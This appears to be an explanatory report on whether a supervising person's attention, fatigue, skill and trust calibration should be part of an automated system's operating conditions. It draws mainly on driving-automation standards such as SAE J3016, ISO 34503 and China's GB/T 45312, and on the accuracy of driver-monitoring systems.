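# Making the human operator's state a condition for an AI system to act

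## What is an operating envelope, and which parts of an operator's state could belong in it?

An operating envelope is the full set of conditions under which an automated system may act. For a car, the list usually covers the type of road, the traffic, the weather and the speed. A car might steer and control its own speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road and corrects it when necessary. On Monday evening the driver is rested. On Tuesday the car makes the same trip at the same hour in the same dry weather, but the driver slept only three hours the night before and is starting to nod off. The two trips are identical by the usual list, so a system that may drive on Monday may also drive on Tuesday, even though the driver can no longer be relied on to correct it.

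The missing item is operator state, which here means the supervising person's attention, fatigue, skill and trust calibration (how closely the person's reliance on the system matches what it can do) when the system acts.

### The operational design domain

The car industry mostly uses a narrower term, the operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering association SAE International, which also sets out the 0 to 5 scale of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which a manufacturer specifically designed a system or one of its features, "including, but not limited to" restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a feature that drives only on fully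 access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained road. All the conditions must hold at once. The manufacturer chooses them, and SAE notes that the choice can reflect revenue and risk management as well as technical limits. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, uses the same wording for its definition.

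Manufacturers draw such a boundary because they can often demonstrate safe automated driving only under some conditions. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for the car industry, traces the limits to what the sensors can make out (cameras may work poorly in low, bright sun) and to how the vehicle behaves (stopping distances grow on ice). The developer must then show that the car drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Hawkins also warns that if developers leave an important condition out of the ODD, they may never examine it, which can lead to an unforeseen hazard. This warning seems to apply to a sleepy supervisor as well as an icy road when the safety case depends on human supervision.

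Whether an ODD can include facts about a person depends on how one reads "not limited to". *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) reads it strictly. It defines the operational domain as the physical surroundings, the weather and the traffic, and the ODD as a subset of that domain, so an ODD cannot include facts about the driver. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) reads it more loosely, suggesting that an ODD could include a minimum age, or physical and cognitive abilities, for people who travel alone in an automated vehicle. However, these people are passengers and do not supervise the vehicle. Chinese standards have a separate, wider term, the operational design condition, which includes the state of the driver and occupants.

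Shipping has a broader term, the "operational envelope". Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, object that the ODD leaves out how people and automation share control. They consider this a serious gap because they expect most autonomous ships to keep depending on human operators, so their operational envelope includes that division of responsibility. Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, has since described the operational envelope as an extension of the ODD that covers, among other things, the allocation of tasks between people and automation. According to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*, the International Maritime Organization adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, with effect from 1 July. The code's chapter on operational context has a joint heading for the operational envelope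 and the ODD, near others on fallback and human oversight. However, a division of responsibility doesn't describe the operator's state. It specifies, for example, that an officer must take the controls when an alarm sounds, but not whether the officer on duty is fit to do so.

### What the person has to do at each SAE level

SAE sorts driving features by who does which part of the work. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching for and responding to hazards. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel. The table's first three columns summarize SAE's scheme, and the last adds what it implies for the person.

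| SAE level | What the system does while on | What the person must do | Human failures that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing sustained; it may warn, or brake in an emergency | Drive | All those of ordinary driving |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest, supervise, and decide when the system should be on | The same, plus mistakes about what the system covers |
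| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, respond to what the system misses, take over at once | Inattention, drowsiness, over-trust, poor driving skill |
| 3, conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | Stay able to drive, and take over on request | Sleep, incapacity, slow or unskilled takeover |
| 4, high automation | Performs the whole task within its ODD, and copes by itself when it cannot go on | Nothing while the system is on | None while the system is on; unfitness matters if the person resumes driving |
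| 5, full automation | The same, with no ODD limit | Nothing while the system is on | As at Level 4 |

The drowsy driver in the opening case is using a Level 2 system and is failing at two jobs. The driver has to watch the road, because a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, and also has to decide whether the system should be on. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 features to enforce their own ODD limits and not turn on outside them. It doesn't expect this at Levels 1 and 2, where the driver has to keep the system within its limits.

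At Level 3, the same driver may look away from the road but may not sleep. At Level 4, the driver can even sleep safely. In SAE's example, a person is asleep when the freeway ends and doesn't resume driving, so the system stops the car without help.

SAE assigns a level according to the manufacturer's design intent, not the person's behavior. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, and a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat at Level 3 still has the role of taking over. A "Level 3" label is therefore no evidence that anybody is ready to do so.

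The obvious remedy is to monitor the person, though there is some disagreement about the levels of automation at which this is worth doing. SAE considers monitoring mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, because road evidence has not shown significant misuse of Level 1 features, and from Level 4 upwards the system can stop safely by itself. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, recommend continuous monitoring from Level 0 to Level 2, and at Level 3 monitoring to establish whether the driver could take over now or in the near future. The two positions address somewhat different problems, since SAE is concerned with people misusing automation, and Halin and colleagues with people being unfit to drive, which is dangerous even in a car with no automation.

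SAE's scheme, set out in document J3016, focused at first on common technical terms and later expanded to recognise human roles, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the document's tenth anniversary. It may change again, since ISO, the international standards body, lists its equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

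### Handing the driving back

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat is the fallback-ready user, whom SAE International defines as someone properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and receptive to the system's requests and to evident vehicle failures. Being receptive requires less than monitoring. SAE compares it to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored the telephone. If a tyre bursts, the fallback-ready user should feel the car pull to one side and act even without a request from the system, but SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror.

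A takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") is the system's signal that the person must promptly resume driving or otherwise deal with the situation. For example, a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams might reach a crash scene it cannot handle. It issues the request and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and then the person takes over and steers around the wreckage.

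When driving on is impossible or unwise, the aim is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. At Level 3, the fallback-ready user decides whether to stop. Some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition themselves in certain situations, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder, but SAE's definition requires the system to do so whenever necessary only at Level 4 and above. If a Level 3 user never responds, the vehicle may stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" rather than a minimal risk condition because it happens after the automated driving system has disengaged or failed.

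Rødseth and colleagues put the timing problem in a form that applies to cars as well as ships. Let $T_{MR}$ be the longest time the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act, and let $T_{DL}$ be the shortest time for which the automation can keep things safe alone. The arrangement is safe only if

$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}.$$

Their rough figures for $T_{MR}$ on a ship are 20 minutes if the crew is asleep and one minute if the crew is awake but busy with something else. The inequality can hold in one case and fail in the other, even if the ship, the sea and the software are the same. Similarly, if the driver of a Level 3 car is asleep instead of awake, $T_{MR}$ is much longer but $T_{DL}$ is unchanged. Of all the ways to include a person in an operating envelope, this is the easiest to make exact, but it reduces the person to a single number, and an operator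 who reaches the controls in time may still do the wrong thing.

### Four parts of operator state

Attention is the part of an operator's state that changes fastest. A driver who reaches for a phone or drifts into thought can lose it and regain it within seconds. A camera can track where the eyes point, but that is only part of attention. The surveys that Halin and colleagues collected also cover cognitive distraction, in which the eyes may stay on the road while the mind is elsewhere.

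Fatigue builds over minutes and hours. Nobody can observe it directly, but it produces signs such as a change in how often the person blinks. The number of hours a person has been awake or on duty also gives some warning before any sign appears.

Skill normally changes over months, as people learn, or as they lose practice. No sensor will pick it up in a driver who is sitting still while the car does the work. The evidence lies in licences, training records and tests, or in how the person performs when a takeover comes, which is late to find out. Halin and colleagues organise driver state under drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotions and being under the influence; neither skill nor trust is on the list. (Alcohol and strong emotion have no separate place among the four parts here, and bear on supervision mostly through attention and the ability to drive.)

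Trust calibration has no timescale of its own, because it describes a relation between a person and a particular system doing a particular task. The standard account is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is how closely that trust matches what the automation can do.

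Over-trust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-trust (Lee and See call it "distrust") lies below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefit. An envelope should guard against both, although over-trust is plainly the more dangerous in a supervisor.

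Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A driver with poor resolution trusts the car nearly as much in fog as in sunshine. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function and a particular moment. A driver may be right to trust the car's lane keeping on an open motorway but wrong to trust it at roadworks five minutes later.

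Lee and See also separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Reliance is more useful for an operating condition because it can cause harm and an observer can see it. But to judge whether the reliance is well placed, the observer must also know what the system can do at that moment, and may not. A questionnaire about general attitudes is a poor substitute. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This is a single, unexpected result, but it counts against sorting people into safe and unsafe supervisors by temperament.

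### Gates, continuing conditions and triggers

A condition can be used in three ways. It can be a requirement for starting the system, as when a Level 3 feature will not engage off the motorway. It can be a requirement for continuing, which the system keeps checking while it runs. It can also be a trigger, so that its failure sets off a response fixed in advance. One of SAE International's examples illustrates the last two. A Level 3 highway feature requires clearly visible lane lines. If they fade for a short stretch, the feature continues with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead, but if they fade for longer, it issues a takeover request.

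Some parts of the operator's state suit a gate, while others need a continuing condition. Skill will hardly change during a trip, so it suits a gate. Attention needs a continuing condition, because a driver who was alert on the slip road may be reading messages two minutes later. That condition needs some tolerance, as with the gap in the lane lines, since even good drivers look away from the road to read a sign or adjust the heating. Fatigue could be both, because a driver may pass a check at the start and fail it an hour later. Trust calibration is hard to fit into either, because over-trust may not show until the system reaches a situation it cannot handle.

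Once the ODD's conditions no longer hold, Hawkins says the system can get to a safe state either by handing control back to the human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition. Handing back control is sensible if heavy rain ended the ODD, but if the condition that failed was the driver's alertness, it gives the car to someone who has just become unfit to supervise it.

The question is whether the operating envelope should include the supervising person's state, alongside road type, weather and speed, so that a system's permission to act depends on it. Most of the evidence comes from cars, aircraft and trains. The question also arises for general-purpose AI assistants, which are language-model systems that answer questions and carry out tasks across many fields. Their users approve actions and rely on advice, sometimes when tired, inexpert or vulnerable, and it is not obvious how much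 of what holds for a motorway driver also holds for them.

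## Do current standards count the driver among a system's operating conditions?

International car standards mostly leave the driver out of the operating conditions, while Chinese standards include the driver under a separate term. SAE International's open-ended definition of the operational design domain (ODD) allows a manufacturer to include the driver's alertness but doesn't require it.

### ISO 34503 and the Chinese taxonomy

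ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, is the international standard for writing an operational design domain (ODD), mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its three headings are scenery (whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). There is no heading for the driver. Annex A discusses "operational design conditions", which add aspects internal to the vehicle, but the annex is informative, meaning that it imposes no requirements. A note in the main text describes the annex's contents as constraints on the system "apart from the ODD". In Britain, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) replaces an earlier British specification with advice on applying the ISO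 standard.

China's equivalent of the SAE scale is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), or GB/T 40429. Its operational design domain (ODD) is narrower than SAE's and covers only external conditions, typically roads, traffic, weather and light. The standard also defines a broader operational design condition (ODC), which includes the ODD, the states of the vehicle, driver and occupants, and anything else the system needs to work.

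Under the Chinese scheme, a Level 4 system may activate only when its ODC is met. It must also identify whether the driver and occupants meet their part of the ODC. If they stop meeting it and nobody answers a takeover request, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Even a Level 5 system, whose ODD has no limits, may activate only when its ODC is met. In principle, a car able to drive anywhere could still be unable to set off because the people inside don't meet the ODC.

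However, the Level 4 clause on drivers and occupants ends with "if any", so the manufacturer does not have to set any conditions on them. That is reasonable at Level 4, where the person in the driver's seat may sleep, but it means that the taxonomy allows conditions on the driver's state without requiring them.

### The dispute at the United Nations

The same difference came up in FRAV, an informal UN working group on functional requirements for automated vehicles. In March 2020 the group's American co-chair told WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, that China had proposed the term ODC because the ODD did not cover dependence on the driver's status, according to the meeting reports that accompany FRAV's *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2020). By September the group had finished discussing the ODD, which manufacturers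 were to define themselves, according to its status report, FRAV (2020).

China raised the question again in April 2023, in a submission that GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulation documents, lists as FRAV-39-13. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* reproduces the group's notes on it. China wanted a footnote saying that the ODD "only refers to the vehicle's external environment condition", and that a different term could cover all the conditions together. The United Kingdom objected that a system's maximum speed is part of its ODD but is not external. The Netherlands agreed, pointing out that the ODD of automated lane keeping systems restricts them to a single lane.

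SAE sided with China, arguing that the others were confusing what a system can do with the conditions it works in. In its view, a 60 km/h limit on the system is an internal constraint, while operation on roads of up to 120 km/h is an ODD condition. France preferred to keep the definition unchanged because a footnote might introduce ambiguity. The group accepted the footnote in square brackets, which UN drafts normally use for unsettled text.

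Existing law gave the British some support. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, whose definition of the operational design domain (ODD) lists speed range alongside infrastructure and weather.

Nobody in the 2023 notes argues about the driver. The British and Dutch objections concern speed and lanes, so they don't show support for including driver state in the operational design domain (ODD). China asked for the narrowest ODD and also had the clearest interest in taking the driver's state into account under another name.

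The UN has since drafted a regulation on automated driving systems, which it sent to the contracting parties in July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, covers operational design domains and interactions between system and user as separate topics. This suggests that the UN will deal with the driver mainly through rules on interaction, whatever happens to the footnote.

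### How a Chinese manufacturer lists its conditions

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (GB/T 45312, 2025) gives a working list of operational design conditions (ODC) for systems at Level 3 and above. The standard is recommended, but a mandatory Chinese standard for Level 3 and 4 systems followed in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A manufacturer builds its ODC from a common set of elements. Each entry has a name and a requirement of "allowed" or "not allowed", with a range or degree of severity where yes or no is not precise enough. For example, the manufacturer specifies what size of pothole the system can or cannot accept and how blurred lane markings may be.

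If an element is allowed, the system must recognise it and continue the whole driving task. An element that is not allowed prevents the system from activating or, if it appears during the drive, makes the system exit. In both cases the system must recognise the element and respond with "a reasonable control strategy".

The ODC must be objective and unambiguous enough for engineers to build test scenarios from it, and the system must be able to continuously identify every element in it. A manufacturer may add its own elements if they don't conflict with the common set.

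OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an open-source, machine-readable transcription of the standard, lists 144 elements in seven categories. Five categories make up the operational design domain (ODD): roads, infrastructure, targets such as other road users, weather and digital information. The other two are vehicle state and, under clause 6.3, "driver and passenger state". The standard therefore counts the driver's state as an operating condition on the same footing as weather, at least on paper. OpenODC complains that manufacturers now describe their limits in their own formats, which makes it hard for buyers and regulators to compare cars.

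### Which parts of operator state could go on the list

The continuous-identification rule is hard to meet for the four parts of operator state, and much depends on how the manufacturer words the entry. "Driver is tired" is too vague to test, but a camera can check for "driver's eyes closed for more than two seconds" (an invented example) throughout the trip, and a test engineer can stage it.

The driver's attention can partly serve as an operating condition. At Level 3, the condition need only be that someone is in the seat, awake and able to notice a request to take over. At Level 2, the driver would have to be watching the road, and a camera can continuously check where the driver is looking but not what the driver is thinking.

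The car can detect fatigue to the extent that it shows in the driver's face, eyes or steering, but it cannot observe how long the driver has been awake. A professional driver's record of working hours could supply some of that information before the trip starts, though a driver who was off duty all night may not have slept.

Skill cannot serve as an operating condition if the car has to observe it directly, but it could if the car can rely on a credential. Nagoya University's *Open SDV API Driver API* (2025), a draft software interface for vehicles, lists the driver's authentication, age and licence as data, alongside the direction of the face and how far the eyes are open. A car with such data could look up a licence or a training record and keep checking that the same person is in the seat. But it would be identifying the credential rather than the skill, so someone who passed the test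 ten years ago and has hardly driven since would still satisfy the condition.

Trust calibration fails as an operating condition because a system that misjudges its own abilities cannot detect whether the driver relies on it too much, and that is when over-trust is most dangerous. A training certificate doesn't help much, since it shows only that somebody once explained the limits to the driver, who may have come to expect more after months of uneventful trips.

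ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), the technical specification ISO/TS 5283-1, reports a test-track study in which 21 of the 76 participants crashed into an obstacle even though their eyes were on the road and their hands on the wheel. A monitor that checked only eyes and hands would have passed all 21. When asked why they had not responded, they said they had trusted the car to avoid the collision, though people's explanations of their own behaviour after a crash are imperfect evidence.

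ISO/TS 5283-1 has a vocabulary that covers this case. It defines driver readiness as the driver's current ability to take over some or all of the driving task safely while using automation, and divides it as follows:

- *Availability* covers the basic prerequisites, such as being receptive, alert and physically in a position to act.
- *Engagement* is how far the driver is performing the parts of the driving task that remain with the driver, such as watching for hazards.
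- *Intention to intervene* covers how the driver decides to step in.

The drivers who crashed on the test track appeared available and engaged, but did not decide to act in time. Fatigue belongs mostly under availability and attention under engagement, while trust affects the intention to intervene. The specification has no separate heading for skill, although its overall definition seems to require it. It also discusses combining several measures, since no single one captures readiness.

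It contains no technical requirements, however, and covers only Level 2. GB/T 45312 does contain requirements, but it is written for Level 3 and above and serves only as a reference for other levels. So at Level 2, where a person must supervise the whole time, the standards describe the supervisor's state well but give no general rule for making it an operating condition.

### When the driver has to enforce the ODD

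A Level 2 driver has to keep the system inside its ODD, so the driver's state also affects whether the system stays within its external limits. Cho's MIT thesis, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (2020), uses recent accidents and research on human cognition to identify how drivers fail at this. Sometimes they cannot observe the relevant condition, for example because nothing in the car shows that a sensor is dirty. Sometimes they could observe it but don't, as when a driver looking at a phone misses a roadworks sign. They may also not know the ODD, and so use a motorway-only feature on a country road. (These examples are illustrations.) The causes Cho identifies include over-trust, poor understanding of the automation, and wrong predictions about conditions ahead.

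Several of these causes are part of the operator's state. An ODD that permits only motorways without heavy rain will not keep a Level 2 system off other roads if the driver is too tired to notice where the motorway ends. The external limit then depends on the driver's alertness, which the ODD leaves out.

Cho's method for drawing an ODD also suggests a way to include the driver. It starts from the risk that the automation will fail to perform its function, and the ODD is the set of conditions in which that risk is acceptable. If $c$ stands for the external conditions, $R(c)$ for the risk and $R^*$ for the highest acceptable risk, then

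$$\text{ODD} = \{\,c : R(c) \le R^*\,\}.$$

For a supervised system, a failure usually does harm only if the driver doesn't correct it. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the system fails, $m(c,h)$ the probability that a driver in state $h$ fails to correct it, and $S(c)$ the severity of the result. A simple extension of the formula is then

$$R(c,h) = p(c)\,m(c,h)\,S(c).$$

Suppose a rested driver misses one failure in a hundred and a sleepy driver misses one in ten. On the same road and in the same weather, the risk is ten times higher with the sleepy driver, so a road may be inside the boundary for the rested driver but outside it for the sleepy one. At Level 4 the term $m$ drops out because the design does not rely on anybody to correct the system. This is a fair reason for the Chinese taxonomy to include the words "if any".

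### Should the ODD stay external?

One reason to limit an ODD to external conditions is testing. ISO 34503 requires an ODD to be testable, and engineers use the ODD to sort test scenarios into those inside it, outside it and on its boundary. They can reproduce a lane width or a rate of rainfall more easily than genuine sleepiness, which varies between people. Testing sleepiness on a track also means putting exhausted volunteers in cars.

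Including the driver's state in the ODD could also help manufacturers avoid responsibility for crashes. AVSC, an industry safety consortium, argues that outsiders cannot establish a vehicle's complete ODD by testing the vehicle, so manufacturers have to describe the ODD in enough detail for customers, regulators and road operators. The ODD is therefore the manufacturer's statement of where its product works. If it also included an alert driver as a condition, a manufacturer could respond to almost any crash by claiming that the driver was inattentive and the car was therefore outside its ODD.

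Adding the driver to the ODD would also make the term even harder to define. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* attributes numerous misunderstandings to ambiguous wording in earlier ODD definitions. The FRAV notes support this, as they show that experts could not agree whether a speed limit was a condition or a capability.

These are good reasons to keep the driver out of the ODD, but weaker reasons to keep the driver out of the operating conditions altogether. ISO 34503 recommends comparing the ODD with the "target operational domain", the conditions the system will meet in actual use, because the gap shows the system's limitations. If both cover only the surroundings, the comparison will not show that some users will be half asleep, which is the kind of omission Hawkins warns about.

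A separate term such as the ODC avoids most of the trouble. Engineers can keep testing the external ODD as before, and list and test the driver's state separately. Some of these tests don't need exhausted volunteers. To check a "not allowed" entry for closed eyes, a tester can close both eyes and confirm that the system does not start, though this won't show how well the car detects real drowsiness.

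The State Administration for Market Regulation's rules in GB/T 45312 also largely address the worry about responsibility. A manufacturer that lists a drowsy driver as "not allowed" must build a system that detects drowsiness and responds to it, so it cannot simply print the condition in the manual and blame the driver afterwards. But this gives manufacturers a reason to list as few driver conditions as they can, since the system must detect each one. A regulator that wanted the driver's state to count would probably have to set a minimum list.

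## How well can a car detect a tired or inattentive driver?

Under a standard like China's GB/T 45312, a manufacturer can list a drowsy driver among its operating conditions only if the car can recognise drowsiness throughout the trip. Cars are best at recognising long glances away from the road. They are much worse at detecting sleepiness before the eyes start to close, and they can barely detect a wandering mind.

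### From the steering wheel to the eyelids

The oldest method monitors steering and lane position rather than the driver. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets the EU's approval test for drowsiness warnings, describes the usual signs: the driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in its lane varies more. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, dates the first such system in a production car to 2007, when Volvo used a forward-facing camera to track lane position. Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with a system that analysed steering. Such systems are cheap because the car already has the sensors, and many also use the time of day and the length of the drive. However,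 side winds and bumpy roads can cause errors, and the systems typically work only above town driving speeds.

Automation removes most of this evidence. When a Level 2 system steers, the steering pattern comes from the system and not the driver. Halin and colleagues note that speed likewise gives no information about the driver while adaptive cruise control is setting it. A torque sensor or a capacitive sensor in the rim can still detect the driver's touch on the wheel, but drivers have defeated some of these systems by attaching weights to it. Even a real hand on the wheel doesn't show where the driver is looking.

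Manufacturers have therefore turned to cameras that face the driver. A typical system works roughly as follows:

1. An infrared lamp lights the driver's face and a camera records it, so the system also works in the dark.
2. Software finds the face in each frame and marks fixed points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids.
3. From the layout of those points, the software estimates which way the head is facing (the head pose).
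4. It then estimates which way the eyes are pointing, and combines this with the head pose to work out what the driver is looking at.
5. It measures how far each eye is open. One common measure is the eye aspect ratio, the height of the eye opening divided by its width.
6. A fixed rule or a trained model combines these measurements over seconds or minutes and assigns a state, such as "distracted" or "drowsy".

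An error early in the chain affects every later step. For example, dark sunglasses may prevent the system from measuring gaze and eyelids, though it can still measure head pose, and it then misses a driver who reads a phone without moving their head. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European safety-rating scheme for new cars, calls looking away with only the eyes a "lizard" movement, and turning the head first with the eyes following an "owl" movement.

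### Measuring sleepiness

To test a drowsiness detector, engineers need a separate measure of the driver's sleepiness. The usual one is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). The most important boundary is between 7, sleepy but with no effort to keep awake, and 8, sleepy and with some effort. The European Commission requires a warning at 8 or above and permits one at 7. In its approval test, participants rate themselves about every five minutes, and each rating applies to the five minutes before it. These ratings are a rather coarse reference because people must judge their own sleepiness while sleepy.

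PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure, is a measurement that a camera can make. It is the share of time that the eyes are more than 80% closed. If $o(t)$ is how far the eye is open at time $t$, from 0 (shut) to 1 (wide open), then over a period of length $T$

$$\text{PERCLOS} = \frac{100\%}{T} \times \big(\text{time during which } o(t) < 0.2\big).$$

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a driver's eyes are nearly shut, so nine seconds in a minute gives a PERCLOS of 15%. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, traces the measure to work by Wierwille and colleagues in 1994. In 1998, Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and found that PERCLOS tracked their lapses in a reaction-time test better than brain signals or blinks did. PERCLOS also rises when sleepy people start to miss sounds, so it reflects more than the loss of vision from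 closed eyes.

Researchers calculate PERCLOS in different ways. Abe lists studies that count an eye as closed when it is less than 20%, 25% or 30% open. Some studies exclude blinks shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds, while others include all blinks. Recording rates range from 2 to 120 frames per second, and at three frames per second a device can hardly distinguish a blink from a slow closure. A PERCLOS of 15% from one device may therefore not mean the same as 15% from another.

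### Euro NCAP's thresholds

Euro NCAP divides driver states into *transient* and *non-transient*. A transient state briefly takes the driver's focus off driving, but the driver can end it immediately, for example by looking up from a phone. A non-transient state reduces the driver's capability, and the driver needs time away from driving to recover. A microsleep may last only a second, but it is non-transient because the driver is still fatigued after waking. The distinction is useful for an operating envelope because a driver can refocus during a trip but can't restore alertness by trying harder.

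The table combines the definitions with the performance that Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) recommends. The recommended figures are not pass marks.

| State | What counts | Share of cases to detect | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transient* | | | |
| Long distraction | One look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds | 80% (60% for eye-only glances at mirrors or instruments) | 1 in 20 hours |
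| Short distraction | Glances away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Phone use | Repeated glances at a phone | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| *Non-transient* | | | |
| Drowsiness | KSS above 7, or an equivalent | 40% | 1 in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
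| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

The guidance also has a category for impairment by alcohol or drugs but sets no detection rate for it. At 120 km/h a car covers 100 metres in three seconds, so even a system that works perfectly lets the driver travel a long way with closed eyes before it reports sleep.

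Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) explains how laboratories check these claims. To test for distraction, a tester drives straight ahead at 20 to 80 km/h, watches the road for four seconds and then looks at a randomly chosen place, such as the passenger footwell. The warning for a long distraction must come within 0.2 seconds of the time the manufacturer declared. The tester wears one accessory, randomly chosen from a list of items that can obstruct the camera. To simulate an unresponsive driver, the tester closes both eyes for at least 13 seconds, or stares at their lap for at least 14, and doesn't react until the car has finished its emergency response. Laboratories run these tests in dry weather and avoid driving into or away from direct sun.

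Euro NCAP has no routine test of this kind for drowsiness, because testers can't make themselves sleepy on command the way they can close their eyes. It relies instead on the manufacturer's dossier and reserves the right to investigate. For drowsiness, the rating therefore depends more on the manufacturer's own evidence than it does for any other state, even though drowsiness most needs a realistic test.

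The rarest errors are also hard to check. The dossier guidance suggests counting false alerts over 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and the same by night. If false alerts occur at random, being 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alert. The suggested total of 60 to 200 hours is enough to check the false-alert rate for distraction, but not for microsleep, sleep or an unresponsive driver.

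### How accurate are the systems?

When Deans and colleagues reviewed the market in 2025, they found no published accuracy results from a standardised test for any system on sale. A buyer could know that a factory-fitted system had passed its approval test, but not whether it was better than a competitor's.

The approval test sets a low bar. The European Commission's rules require a manufacturer to test the system on at least ten participants, and it must detect on average more than 40% of their drowsy episodes (35% on an open road). Alternatively, the manufacturer can show statistically that detection exceeds 20% for about 95% of participants. The Commission justifies these figures by saying that the technology is immature and that drowsiness affects people in different ways.

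The scoring is also lenient. A warning counts as correct if the participant's rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher, although the required threshold is 8. If a participant goes from 7 to 8 without a warning and then back to 7, it doesn't count as a miss. Manufacturers are supposed to minimise errors, but the rules set no numerical limit on false alarms, so a system that warned everybody every five minutes would easily meet the 40% requirement.

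Research papers report much higher figures. Deans and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Albadawi and colleagues in which camera systems achieved between 72% and 99.6% accuracy, but the tests were mostly in laboratories, used different methods and often relied on acted behaviour such as fake yawns. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) shows how little such a figure can mean. An ordinary webcam detected closed eyes correctly 92% of the time, with false alarms in 6% of cases and misses in about 3%. But the test had only ten users, who were typing at a computer, and the system only had to detect closed eyes, which is much easier than detecting sleepiness.

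Brain activity is a stronger reference. *Real-time driver drowsiness detection using transformer architectures* summarises a simulator study that compared eye tracking with electrical recordings from the brains of 53 people. One classifier was right 88% to 91% of the time and another only 77% to 83%, so accuracy depended heavily on the choice of classifier. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes a 30-person simulator study in which a model using heart and breathing data was 91% accurate with three levels of drowsiness but 67% accurate with five. Part of that drop occurs because a guess is less likely to be right with five levels. A car that must warn at KSS 8 needs to make this kind of fine distinction.

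The experiments on PERCLOS that Abe collects have smaller claims and better references, since most compare people after sleep loss with people who are rested. The results are mixed:

- On a real motorway, 89 drivers using automated steering and speed control had higher PERCLOS at night than by day.
- On a closed track, PERCLOS rose in 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 after 29 hours awake. It did not change in 17 drivers aged 50 to 65, even though the older drivers kept their lane less well when sleep-deprived.
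- In a simulator, 41 adults who had lost up to four hours of sleep showed no change.
- When 22 young adults missed a night's sleep, one device showed no change in PERCLOS while another recorded more eye closure in the same people.

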